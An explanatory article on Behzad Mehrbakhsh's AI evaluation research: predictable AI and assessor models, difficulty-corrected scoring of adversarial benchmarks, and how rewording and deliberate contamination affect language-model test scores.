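# Behzad Mehrbakhsh on instance difficulty, assessor models and predictable AI

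## Behzad Mehrbakhsh and the aims of predictable AI

Behzad Mehrbakhsh is a researcher in AI evaluation, the study of how to test AI systems and interpret the results. They did their doctoral research at VRAIN, the AI institute of the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain. Their thesis, "Contamination in AI Evaluation", is dated 23 April 2026 on VRAIN's *PhD Thesis* page. Their two supervisors, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and José Hernández-Orallo, are also their regular co-authors. Martínez-Plumed is an associate professor of computer science at the university and has worked on policy projects with the European Commission, according to the OECD profile *Fernando Martínez-Plumed*. Hernández-Orallo won a place in 2026 on the scientific committee of 60 experts that advises the EU's AI Office on the AI Act, according to VRAIN's *Newsletter jul 2026* (2026).

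dblp's *Behzad Mehrbakhsh* page, part of a bibliography of computer science, lists six works between 2023 and February 2026. Mehrbakhsh is first author of four. One, from 2023, deals with adversarial benchmarks, which are test sets deliberately enriched with questions that earlier systems got wrong. The other three deal with contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants of them in a model's training data. The latest of these appeared in 2025: Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *Contamination Budget*, studied contamination that someone carries out on purpose, to inflate a score or to repair a model's mistakes.

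The two remaining works come from large teams. "General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" (2025) has 26 authors. "Predictable artificial intelligence", by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, has 15, most of them listed alphabetically, so Mehrbakhsh's ninth place does not indicate the size of their contribution. The paper's contribution statement lists Mehrbakhsh under drafting and editing the text but not under conceptualization. Since all six works have several authors, the views in them are not Mehrbakhsh's alone. The predictable-AI paper, which first circulated in 2023 and appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026, is the broadest statement of the research's aims.

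### Instances, averages and difficulty

In these papers, a task is a collection of instances. For example, adding two numbers is a task, and "1+1=" and "712+123=" are two of its instances. A benchmark is a fixed set of instances with a rule for marking the answers. The result is usually an average score, the share of instances that a system gets right. Instance difficulty is a number that measures how hard an instance is, chosen so that systems generally do worse as it rises. The longer sum would normally be rated more difficult, though how to measure difficulty is itself a research problem.

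An average score doesn't show where a system fails. Two systems might each get 80% of sums right, and so rank equally on a benchmark, even though one fails only on long sums and the other fails at random. Someone with a short sum can rely on the first system but can't tell whether the second will get it right.

Zhou and colleagues make the same point with six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F. All six have the same average validity, 62.5%, where a fully valid journey is one that ends safely at the destination. Journeys vary in two features, how winding the road is and how foggy the weather is. Car A's failures depend only on the bends and car B's only on the fog, while predicting the failures of C and D requires both features. The failures of E and F follow no simple rule in either feature, and perhaps no rule at all. A passenger with a map can decide whether to get into car A, but knows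 only the 62.5% average for car F.

The cars are an illustration. The paper reports no new experiments and takes its evidence from earlier studies, but it adds a way to state the problem. A validity indicator is any measurable outcome of using an AI system that someone may want to predict, such as correctness, safety, energy use or the number of customers a marketing speech persuades. The base system is the AI system whose success or failure someone wants to predict, here the software that drives the car. An assessor is a separate model, trained on test results, that takes a description of the journey and, without having to plan a route, returns a probability that the car will arrive safely.

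### Unpredictability and the Brier score

How unpredictable a system is depends on who is trying to predict it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the preprint of the paper, makes the point that some phenomena look unpredictable only until a better method finds the pattern. So the definition fixes in advance a family of predictors, F, and a budget, b, which limits what they may use: computing power, data, time, number of parameters. Unpredictability, Q, is the lowest expected loss that any predictor within that family and budget can reach:

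Q(p, E, F_b) = min over p̂ in F_b of the expected value of S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v )

The ecosystem E supplies an instance i, a system s and a user u, and the predictor p̂ gives probabilities for the validity V. The outcome v then occurs with true probabilities p, and the scoring rule S measures how far off the forecast was. The expected value averages this loss over the possible instances, systems, users and outcomes, and the best predictor in the family is the one with the lowest average.

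The authors want S to be a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss only by giving the true probabilities. One such rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better.

For the cars, the family consists of logistic functions, S-shaped curves that turn features into a probability between 0 and 1, and the budget is the number of features they may use. Q is low for A and B with one feature. C and D need two features for a low Q, and E and F have a high Q even with two. If every journey either succeeds or fails, a forecaster who ignores the road and answers 62.5% each time has a Brier score of 0.625 × 0.375, about 0.234, on all six cars. A lower score indicates that the forecaster is using knowledge of the road.

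Q is the minimum loss over a family of predictors, but researchers can seldom search the whole family. They measure the loss of the best predictor they managed to train, which, apart from sampling error, is only an upper bound on Q. A high measured loss may mean that the system is erratic, or just that the assessor is poor.

Some loss can remain even with a perfect predictor. Take a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and a forecaster who knows this and always says 0.7. On heads the gap is 0.3, which squares to 0.09; on tails it is 0.7, which squares to 0.49. The expected Brier score is therefore

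0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

A constant forecast f has an expected score of 0.21 + (f − 0.7)², so 0.7 is the best choice. Always forecasting 1 averages 0.30, and always forecasting 0.5 averages 0.25. The fixed 0.21 reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that no further knowledge can remove. The squared term reflects epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data or a better predictor can reduce.

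The distinction explains why Zhou and colleagues want to predict validity rather than behaviour. A car's exact path depends on every other driver and pedestrian, and most of that is noise to a forecaster. Whether the car arrives is a coarser question and less random, although another driver's sudden swerve can still make the forecast wrong. People also often don't want predictable behaviour. Someone who asks a language model for a wedding invitation hopes for fresh wording, but would still like to know beforehand whether the result will be any good.

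### The validity envelope

An unreliable system becomes useful if people can tell where it works and use it only in those cases. The validity envelope is the set of conditions under which a system is reliably predicted to work well enough. Formally, it is the largest part of the ecosystem E in which expected validity is at least ω and the predictor's expected loss is at most σ. For car A, the envelope might include every road below a certain windingness, in any weather. For car F, a simple predictor may find no such region.

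The formula needs the limit on loss because it computes expected validity from the predictor's own estimates. Without the limit, an assessor that greatly overestimated validity would place every instance inside the envelope.

An operator can apply the idea through a reject rule, which runs the system only when the predicted probability of success reaches some threshold. If the assessor is well calibrated, so that journeys with a 70% forecast succeed about 70% of the time, raising the threshold increases the share of valid journeys among those that go ahead. It also cancels more journeys that would have gone well.

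### Who predicts, and when

Zhou and colleagues call a predictor anticipative if it makes its forecast before the system runs, using only the instance, the system and the user. A reactive predictor also uses the system's output, and judges it before anyone acts on it, as a content filter does with a chatbot's answer. Judging a finished output is easier, but it requires running the whole system first, and sometimes the forecast then comes too late to be useful. A self-driving car's output, for example, is the journey, and a passenger wants the forecast before getting in.

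The paper names three candidates for the job of predictor: people, the base system itself, and an external model.

People already make such forecasts whenever they decide not to ask a chatbot something they expect it to get wrong, but the evidence suggests they don't do it well. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, several of the same authors found that language models do worse on questions that people rate as harder, so human judgements of difficulty are informative. But people made poor use of that information when they had to spot wrong answers. Dreyfuss and Raux, in experiments that Zhou and colleagues describe, found that participants judged an AI system as they would judge a person. They lost trust in it after one mistake on a question they thought was easy, and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, the score they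 would have got by answering "50%" every time, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor.

Many machine-learning systems attach a confidence to their outputs, so the base system can forecast its own success. This can work well. On one data-formatting task, the confidence of GPT-3 models was slightly more accurate than an external assessor. The authors still have several objections. The system must run before it can report a confidence. In a language model, the confidence usually belongs to single tokens, which are fragments of words, rather than to the whole task. Training on human preferences has also damaged calibration that was good beforehand. And if developers train one system both to perform tasks well and to forecast its success, they may improve one at the expense of the other.

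An external assessor avoids most of this. It can reject a hopeless request before the expensive system starts, and it can use information the base system lacks, such as a stronger system's failure on a similar instance. Developers can also build separate assessors for safety, cost and fairness. But they need a record of success or failure on each instance, which a published average does not provide.

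### Predictability before performance

Zhou and colleagues hold that predictability should take priority over performance. Software engineers can verify a program against a specification, they argue, but nobody has a full specification for a general-purpose system that people use for everything. Nobody expects such a system to handle every input either, and it can be worth having if it handles some. Machine-learning researchers report averages, which don't help the passenger of car F. Zhou and colleagues see room for a third standard between proof and average performance, the "predictably valid" system, whose good and bad cases people can know in advance.

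They call predictability a precondition for five things that people want from AI, and run the car through each:

- Trust: a passenger can rely on the car to the right degree by checking the road and the weather, without any idea of how the software works.
- Liability: it depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm. After a crash on a foggy mountain road, what matters is whether any diligent method would have predicted it.
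- Control: a human at the wheel can take over in time only if they know early enough which stretches the car will handle badly. Otherwise their presence gives a "false sense of security".
- Alignment: after a heavy dinner, a passenger asks for the shortest way home, and the car takes a gentle detour because winding roads have made this passenger sick before. Whether that counts as a success depends on the passenger, so the predictor needs the user among its inputs.
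- Safety: the car should refuse routes where the estimated risk is high, or where the estimate is too uncertain.

Predictability is directly linked to control and safety, because both essentially involve acting on a forecast. Its link to alignment is weaker. The dinner example shows that a forecast of validity must account for the user, but reliably predicting that a car will disregard its passenger's interests does not change how the car behaves.

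The paper also states its central claim in a weaker and a stronger form. In the discussion of the cars, more predictable systems are preferable "all else being equal"; in the abstract, predictability should come before performance. The six cars support only the weaker claim, since their averages are identical by design. To see what the stronger claim would need, let a good journey be worth 1, a failed one −c, and staying at home 0. A car that succeeds 62.5% of the time with no pattern is worth 0.625 − 0.375c per journey. This is negative once c exceeds about 1.67, so a sensible passenger would never use the car. If the passenger can foresee every failure, a car with the same average is worth 0.625 however large c is, because the passenger stays at home whenever it would fail.

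Predictability becomes more valuable as failures become more harmful. Suppose a car succeeds 99.9% of the time and fails at random. Its value is 0.999 − 0.001c, where c is the harm of a failure divided by the benefit of a success, so it beats the perfectly predictable car until c reaches 374. A fatal crash may well be that harmful, but a misfiled complaint won't be. The priority that Zhou and colleagues ask for makes sense where failures are grave and refusing does little harm, but it is too strong as a general rule.

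### The system that always fails

A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, because a predictor that answers "failure" every time makes no mistakes. Q is then zero, as it is for a system that always succeeds. A system that usually fails can also produce a good score. If a car arrives on a random 5% of its journeys, a forecaster who always says 5% gets a Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Lower scores are better, and the same kind of constant forecast for a car that arrives 62.5% of the time gets 0.234. A low score may therefore result from a good assessor or just from a car that rarely arrives.

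Zhou and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They answer that developers should not minimise unpredictability alone, but look for the Pareto frontier, the set of options where any gain in predictability means some loss of validity, and vice versa. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents carried out navigation tasks, the entrant Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable. They suggest that plotting both qualities could show Juohmaru to be preferable. However, neither agent dominates when one is more accurate and the other more predictable, so the plot alone can't determine which is preferable. The choice also depends on how serious a failure would be.

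They also mention measures that combine the two goals into one number, such as the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. This curve shows how accurate a system is on the cases it still handles as a reject rule removes more cases. A system that always fails scores zero on this measure, because it has no correct answers however many cases are rejected. This reply meets the objection, but it makes predictability one of two goals to balance, which is a more modest position than putting it first.

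Making a system simpler does not necessarily make its errors easier to predict. If a classifier sends every consumer complaint to the same department, its outputs are easy to predict. But predicting when it will be wrong requires working out which department each complaint belongs to, which is the problem the classifier was supposed to solve.

### How the aim differs from neighbouring fields

The complaint classifier is about as easy to explain as a system can be, so it also shows why predictable AI differs from explainable AI. Researchers in explainable AI try to find out why a system made a particular decision, usually afterwards. When a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, Zhou and colleagues want to know whether anyone could have predicted the failure. Their assessor can learn from enough past results without any information about how the robot works internally.

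Uncertainty estimation is much more closely related to predictable AI, since a system's confidence in its own answer is one of the three kinds of predictor in the paper. The two differ mainly in scope. Confidence estimates usually concern correctness and depend on the technique behind the particular model, whereas an external assessor can predict other outcomes, work before the system runs, and cover systems that don't produce confidence estimates.

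Full verification requires showing that the system meets its specification. Predictable AI requires only estimates of how likely the system is to succeed, with failures expected outside the conditions in which it works reliably. This makes predictable AI possible for systems that nobody can verify. It also gives weaker assurance, because an assessor learns those conditions from past tests and may be wrong about cases unlike any in its records.

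## Correcting scores on adversarial benchmarks for difficulty

Once AI systems do well on a benchmark, researchers often replace it or add harder instances. Systems now reach that point quickly. They took about 15 years to surpass human performance on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but only about a year on GLUE, a set of language tasks. An adversarial benchmark changes more gradually, because its makers add to the old test instead of replacing it. The added instances can be ordinary ones, such as a photo of a cat half hidden behind a chair, rather than ones altered to fool a system.

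The average score on such a test is hard to interpret because the test contains more hard instances, which lower a system's score even if the system is no worse than before. Developers may also train new systems on the enriched data, which can make them better on hard instances and worse on easy ones. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, separated the two effects by measuring accuracy at each level of difficulty.

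### Measuring difficulty

Some instances have a visible property that makes them hard, such as blur in a photo or the number of digits in a sum. Testers who can measure that property can use it as the difficulty. For most tasks nobody knows which property to use, so researchers use population difficulty, the share of a group of systems that fail on the instance. Developers usually try many systems before choosing one, and they can calculate population difficulty from the results of the rejected systems.

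Population difficulty ignores which systems failed. Suppose only 10% of classifiers label an image correctly. As Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues (2016), in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, pointed out, these could be the best classifiers or an arbitrary 10%, and the failure rate is the same either way. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can tell the two cases apart. It estimates the ability of every system and the difficulty of every instance together, from the full table of right and wrong answers. The probability that a system succeeds follows a logistic curve:

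P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the instance's difficulty, and a is the instance's discrimination, which sets how steeply the probability of success rises with ability. A system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. With a = 1, a system succeeds about 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and about 27% of the time if it is one unit below.

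Discrimination can also be negative, meaning that weak systems do better on the instance than strong ones. The 2016 team added noise to 20 of the 200 points in a toy dataset, then ran 128 classifiers on it. Exactly those 20 points had negative discrimination. A failure rate alone can't separate such faulty instances from hard ones. Neither can the simplest version of item response theory, which gives every instance the same discrimination. If all the systems have tried all the instances, that version ranks the instances in the same order as population difficulty and changes only the spacing between them.

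Both methods need test results, so they can't rate an instance that no system has tried. Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *When AI Difficulty is Easy*, therefore trained models to predict difficulty from an instance's features, such as the pixels of an image. They judged the results more than satisfactory on 15 of 18 benchmarks. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.91 on MNIST and reached 0.96 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photos of ten kinds of object, it never exceeded 0.12. The typical error on CIFAR10 was nearly twice the standard deviation of the difficulties, so predicting the average difficulty for every photo would have been more accurate. The predictions were also poor on two sets of film reviews with fewer than 900 instances each. A shortage of data can't fully explain the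 poor results, because CIFAR10 has 60,000 instances.

### From an average to a curve

A system's average score is the sum, over all instances μ, of the probability p(μ) that the test contains that instance, multiplied by the system's expected result R(μ):

average = Σ p(μ) R(μ)

Drawing an instance at random is equivalent to drawing a difficulty h first and then an instance of that difficulty. For an instance of difficulty h, then, p(μ) = p(h) p(μ | h). Grouping the terms by difficulty gives

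average = Σ p(h) A(h), where A(h) = Σ p(μ | h) R(μ).

A(h) is the system's accuracy at difficulty h, and p(h) is how common that difficulty is in the test. A plot of A(h) against h is the system characteristic curve, which the 2016 paper introduced as the "classifier characteristic curve". The curve can show weaknesses that overall accuracy hides. In one of the paper's examples, a nearest-neighbour classifier with 93% overall accuracy on a set of heart disease records was the best of nine classifiers at low and medium difficulty but the second worst on the hardest records.

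Suppose a system correctly answers 90% of easy instances and 50% of hard ones. On a test with 80% easy and 20% hard instances, it scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. On an adversarial version with equal numbers of each, it scores 70%, although the system is the same. A tester can recover the original score by applying the old 80/20 weights to the 90% and 50% measured on the adversarial test.

Now suppose that training on the adversarial data changes the system's accuracy to 86% on easy instances and 62% on hard ones. Its score on the original mix falls from 82% to 81.2%, but its adversarial score rises from 70% to 74%, which a leaderboard based on the adversarial test would show as progress.

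The recovery works as long as the makers draw instances within each difficulty level as before, so that p(μ | h) is the same in both tests. They can add as many hard instances as they like, provided these are a random sample of the original problem's hard instances. Pollsters use the same arithmetic when they reweight age groups in a sample with too many pensioners. It is natural to group instances by difficulty because that is what the makers of an adversarial benchmark change.

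### The experiment on image classifiers

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10. They took a random quarter of each dataset as the original and drew hard instances from the remaining three quarters. The 2022 study supplied the population difficulty of every image, based on 1,000 systems for MNIST, 449 for Fashion-MNIST and 156 for CIFAR10. They rescaled it to run from 0 to 10 and divided it into five equal ranges, or bins. They then built three adversarial versions of each dataset:

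- The simple version is half ordinary images and half the hardest images from the held-out part.
- The balanced version is similar, but its hard half has equal numbers from each class, such as each digit or type of clothing.
- The double version leaves out the easiest images as well as adding the hardest.

On each version they trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, and a simpler fully connected network, with 20 repetitions. They calculated each network's curve from the adversarial test, reweighted it to the original mix of difficulties, and compared the result with the accuracy they measured on the original distribution. For the simple version, the percentages were:

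| Dataset and network | Adversarial test | Original, measured | Original, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 97.85 | 99.04 | 99.07 |
| MNIST, simple network | 70.94 | 84.19 | 83.56 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 80.21 | 90.74 | 90.13 |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple network | 57.34 | 75.08 | 74.32 |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | 69.05 | 76.69 | 76.42 |
| CIFAR10, simple network | 26.60 | 33.84 | 33.58 |

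A convolutional network trained and tested on the original CIFAR10 data scored 77.11%. A second network, trained and tested on the simple adversarial version, scored 69.05%, about eight points lower. Nearly all of that drop came from the harder test, since the second network scored 76.69% on the original distribution. The remaining difference of 0.42 points is smaller than the usual variation between repetitions.

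The recovered scores for the simple and double versions are all within 0.8 points of the measured ones. The double results are weaker evidence, though, because those test sets have no images in the easiest bin and so no accuracy to reweight there. The paper's main text doesn't explain what value was used instead.

The method failed when the researchers rebalanced the classes. For the simple network on Fashion-MNIST, it estimated an accuracy of 78.75%, but the measured accuracy was 74.97%. If a few types of clothing supply most of the hardest images, balancing the classes raises the share of other types in the hard bins. The network may classify those types more accurately, which would explain why the estimate was too high.

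The curves also showed that networks trained on adversarial data were generally worse than the original network in the easiest three or four bins and better in the hardest one or two. The simple network on CIFAR10 lost the most accuracy. Its accuracy on the original distribution was 43.24% after ordinary training, 33.84% after training on the simple version, and 24.49% after training on the double version, which lacked the easiest images. No network gained more than half a point on the original distribution.

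For adversarial tests, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve, or the area under it if readers want a single number. But the area gives every difficulty equal weight, so it can differ from the score on the original problem.

### The circularity objection

The correction uses difficulty only to sort instances into groups. It does not use difficulty to explain why a system fails on an image, which would seem circular if a "difficult" image is just one that systems fail on. But the difficulty ratings should come from other systems. If testers sorted instances by the failures of the system under test, its accuracy would be 100% on the easy group and 0% on the hard group by definition. The 2023 paper requires a population of systems built with techniques that predate the adversarial changes to the benchmark.

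Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, showed problems with using a single model as the population. They filtered four English-language datasets with each of 18 language models, removing the examples that were easy for that model. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. When the strongest model was used as the filter, no model scored above 45%. The ranking of the models depended on which one was used for filtering, and a model did much worse if it shared its pretrained base with the filter. The filtering also kept a disproportionate number of examples whose labels human annotators disagreed about.

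Estimating difficulty from a large, independent population of systems makes it possible to test whether difficulty predicts a new system's failures. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the results of thousands of language models. They then tested models from the Qwen3 family, which were not in that population, and found that accuracy fell consistently as difficulty rose.

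A mismatch between predicted difficulty and actual errors can also point to a cause other than difficulty. In 2022, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues altered 1,000 MNIST digits to fool a classifier, which then got every one wrong. The difficulty predicted from the pixels rose only from −3.07 to −2.77. Moderate blur raised it by about the same amount but caused only 17% errors, so difficulty can't account for the classifier's total failure on the altered digits, which was due to the attack.

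Population difficulty doesn't explain why systems fail on an instance. If most systems misclassify a photo of a cat, the cat may be hard to see or the label may be wrong. Demand scales, which rate how much of each ability an instance requires, are meant to explain such failures.

Population difficulty also stops distinguishing between instances once every system fails on them. For this reason, Hernández-Orallo (2026) argues in *Artificiality's First Exam* that difficulty based on people or current AI systems "becomes circular, or saturates soon". The paper instead proposes a test in which systems continue a sequence, with difficulty calculated from the rule behind it. A reference language model measures prompts in bits, with less probable wording taking more bits. The difficulty is the fewest bits needed for a prompt that produces the right continuation, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number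 of tokens the model needs to carry out that prompt. Across twelve language models, this difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with performance. The method doesn't need a population that can already solve the instances, but its ratings depend on the choice of reference model. It also requires problems with a known rule, so it doesn't apply to instances such as a photo of a cat.

### Hand-written instances

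In many adversarial benchmarks, people write the hard instances by trying out questions on a system until it fails. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues think the original score can't be recovered in such cases unless someone can work out exactly how the writers changed the mix of instances within each difficulty level.

Suppose the system that gets 90% of easy instances and 50% of hard ones right gets only 30% of the hand-written hard instances right, although they have the same difficulty rating. Reweighting the adversarial results then gives an estimate of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78% for the original benchmark, where the system's true score is 82%. Nobody could detect this error from the adversarial results alone.

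The 2023 experiment didn't include hand-written instances, but even rebalancing the classes, a much milder change, caused an error of nearly four points. Phang and colleagues found that two hand-written language benchmarks were harder for all models, with signs that they were harder still for the models the writers had worked against. Automatic filtering can break the condition too. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that filtering can remove whole skills that the task requires, just because the filtering model already performs well on them.

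The method is therefore of limited use for repairing existing adversarial benchmarks. It is more useful to people building new ones, who can sample hard instances at random within each difficulty level and record how many they added.

### Difficulty in language-model evaluation

The networks in the 2023 experiment were tiny by current standards. The convolutional network for CIFAR10 had about 2.4 million parameters, while large language models have billions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of analysis to language models. Like the 2023 paper, which it doesn't cite, it expresses a benchmark score as performance at each difficulty, weighted by the benchmark's mix of difficulties. Of the 25 benchmarks Sun, Yu and colleagues studied, 10 were far from an even spread of difficulties. An uneven spread is fine if it matches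 the intended use, but otherwise the ranking of models may reflect an arbitrary choice of weights.

Eight of the 25 also had a gap covering at least a tenth of the difficulty range. Reweighting can't fix this, because there are no results in the gap to reweight. Sun and colleagues fill such gaps by having a language model rewrite existing questions until they reach the missing difficulty. But a rewritten question may differ from the original questions of the same difficulty, so this could violate the condition for recovering a score.

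Other researchers have adopted parts of the approach. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) uses population difficulty, with a set of language models as the population. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes a model that predicts a question's difficulty from its content, much as the 2022 study did for images. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), language models marked short answers less accurately as difficulty rose, but their accuracy fell at different rates. Even the model that stayed most accurate on hard answers in one dataset dropped from 67.2% to 12.9% between neighbouring difficulty bins.

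Kordi and colleagues also found that training on hard instances can harm performance on easy ones. They divided each dataset into ten difficulty bins and trained language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time. Training on hard questions often improved results on other hard questions but left results on easy ones unchanged or worse. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions did worse on easy questions than before training. Neither this study nor Sun and colleagues' study compares an original benchmark with an adversarial version of it, so the evidence that a tester can recover the original score still comes from small image classifiers.

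## Difficulty and contaminated test questions

Adding hard instances to a benchmark lowers a system's score, while contamination usually raises it. A language model trained on the question "What is 123 + 456?" and its answer may recall 579 instead of adding the numbers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem, and a fifth of the test questions were in its training data. If it remembers the answers to all of these, it scores 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68%, but it would still solve only 60% of new problems of that kind.

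Searching the training data for test questions catches only some of the contamination. Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024), in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, describe how OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words that appeared in both GPT-3's training data and test questions. This check misses reworded questions, but Yang and colleagues found in 2023 that training on reworded or translated test questions also raises scores. Outsiders also can't search the training data if a company keeps it secret.

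### Rewording the questions

A tester without access to the training data can check for contamination by rewording the questions and running the test again. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) applies this method to many models. The idea is that a model that memorised the published question will do better on the original wording than on a paraphrase, whereas a model that has the skill will do equally well on both.

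That second assumption fails if the new wording makes the questions easier or harder. Say an uncontaminated model scores 70% on the original questions. If the new wording is harder and the score drops to 62%, the model looks contaminated. Or say a contaminated model scores 80%, with ten of those points coming from memory. If the new wording removes that advantage but makes the questions easy enough to add ten points back, the score stays at 80% and nobody notices the contamination. Changing the numbers in a sum carries the same risk, since a longer sum is harder whatever its wording.

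Mehrbakhsh and their three co-authors measured how the wording of addition questions affects a language model's answers. They generated 1,000 pairs of numbers, 100 for each total length from 5 to 14 digits, counting the digits of both numbers together ("829 + 4531" has seven). GPT-4 produced ten wordings, and the researchers discarded three as ambiguous. They then asked Llama-2 7B, a chat model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, the resulting 7,000 questions.

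Wording affected the results even before further training, though much less than the number of digits did. On average, the model did best with "Find the sum of" and worst with "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values".

The researchers then deliberately contaminated the model by fine-tuning it (training it further) on 700 of the sums, each in one of the seven wordings. They kept 300 sums unseen, then tested the model on both groups in all seven wordings. For sums of 5, 6, 7 and 11 digits, the model was more accurate on unseen sums in some wordings than on contaminated sums in others. A tester who compared two such wordings would have mistaken the unseen sums for the contaminated ones.

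In a second experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on the easiest wording and another on the hardest. The copy trained on the easiest wording did better on most of the wordings that neither copy was trained on. This differs from people, who can normally handle the easier wordings of a question if they can handle the hardest.

The third experiment compared varied contamination with repetitive contamination. One copy of the model was trained on each sum in four different wordings, and the other on each sum repeated four times in a single wording picked at random from those four. On the three remaining wordings, the first copy averaged 61.4 and the second 71.0. The authors suggest that varied training adjusts the model's weights to the wordings as well as to the addition, while training on one fixed wording can concentrate on the addition.

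If they are right, the second copy became better at adding, which is different from remembering more answers. The paper reports no separate result for unseen sums in this experiment, so it's hard to tell how much of the ten-point gap comes from memory. The wording may also have contributed, since the second experiment showed that some wordings are better for training than others.

All three experiments used the same small model from 2023 and the same task. Larger and newer models may be less sensitive to phrasing, and sums are unusual because their wording can change completely without changing the problem. The results show that wording can hide or mimic contamination, but not how often this happens on ordinary benchmarks.

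### Separating difficulty from memory

One way to correct for the effect of rewording is to give both versions of the test to other models that can't have seen the original. If a suspect model drops eight points on the reworded version and the other models do too, the new wording is enough to explain the drop. If the others gain four points instead, the suspect model has lost twelve relative to them. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) use this kind of comparison with reference models to measure contamination, which they define as inflated performance that doesn't carry over to reworded or fresh questions.

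The correction is only approximate, because different wordings are hard for different models. Changing which wordings Llama-2 was fine-tuned on changed its results on the others. Averaging over many models, as *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* does, wouldn't solve the problem by itself, since an awkward paraphrase can lower all their scores.

Difficulty can also distort a method that involves no rewording. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations, to rate each question for signs that the model saw it in training. Subtracting accuracy on the quarter of questions with the weakest signs from accuracy on the quarter with the strongest may give a poor estimate of how much that exposure inflated the model's score, because the probe may be picking out easy questions, on which the model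 would have done well anyway. Easy questions tend to be short and formulaic, and probably recur more often online.

The remedy in *Excess Separability* is to estimate each question's population difficulty from a set of reference models, then resample the two quarters until they have the same mix of difficulties. The reference models must predate the benchmark or have training data that someone has checked. Otherwise a leaked question could look easy just because the reference models had memorised it too.

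If contamination raises all scores by similar amounts, it may hardly change the ranking of models, which is the conclusion in the title of *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but an inflated score still overstates the chosen model's chances of succeeding on a particular task.

### Contaminating a model on purpose

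dblp lists another 2024 paper by Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, *Distilling the Effects of Language Model Contamination*, on pages 2298 to 2305 of the proceedings of ECAI, a European AI conference.

The following year, in *Contamination Budget*, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues turned to deliberate contamination. Whether developers add questions to the training data to inflate a score or to repair mistakes, they have to choose which ones. Memorisation isn't always cheating, since no model can name the capital of France unless that fact was in its training data.

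The budget, b, is the total number of training examples the developer can add. Breadth is the number of different instances among them, and depth is the number of times each one appears. If every instance appears r times, the developer can include b/r instances. Suppose a model gets the capitals of both France and Bhutan wrong and the budget is two. The developer can include each question once, or one of them twice. If including each question once would correct neither answer, it may be better to repeat the question about France, which users ask more often.

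The developer wants to maximise the model's average score, weighted by how often each instance comes up. Let r\* be the number of repetitions after which the model always gets an instance right. If r\* is the same for every instance, the best plan is to repeat each instance r\* times, starting with the most common, until the budget runs out.

If r\* varies, frequency alone isn't enough to choose questions well. With a budget of 20 repetitions, a developer does better to choose two questions that each make up 4% of use and need 10 repetitions than one that makes up 6% and needs all 20. Knowing r\* in advance would therefore be useful, so the researchers tested whether difficulty predicts it. They suspected that easy instances are more common and also need fewer repetitions. If so, either kind of developer should start with them.

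### The experiment with 500 training examples

The researchers used four datasets. MMLU-Pro contains demanding multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, and MedMCQA contains four-option questions from medical entrance exams. The other two consist of sums and anagrams of common English words. They calculated population difficulty from the results of 11 language models and divided the instances into five levels. They drew a test set of 500 instances per dataset, 100 from each level, and set aside another 500 to check for side effects.

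The researchers fine-tuned nine of the 11 models, always with 500 training examples. In one version, the examples were the whole test set, with each instance appearing once. In the others, each chosen instance appeared 10, 40 or 100 times, which left room for far fewer instances. They spread the chosen instances evenly over the five difficulty levels.

More repetition generally improved accuracy on the chosen instances. Up to about ten repetitions, the gain was slight, but accuracy on the rest of the task did not fall. With many more repetitions, accuracy on other sums and anagrams declined, and on unseen anagrams it fell below that of the original models. The decline was small on the two multiple-choice datasets.

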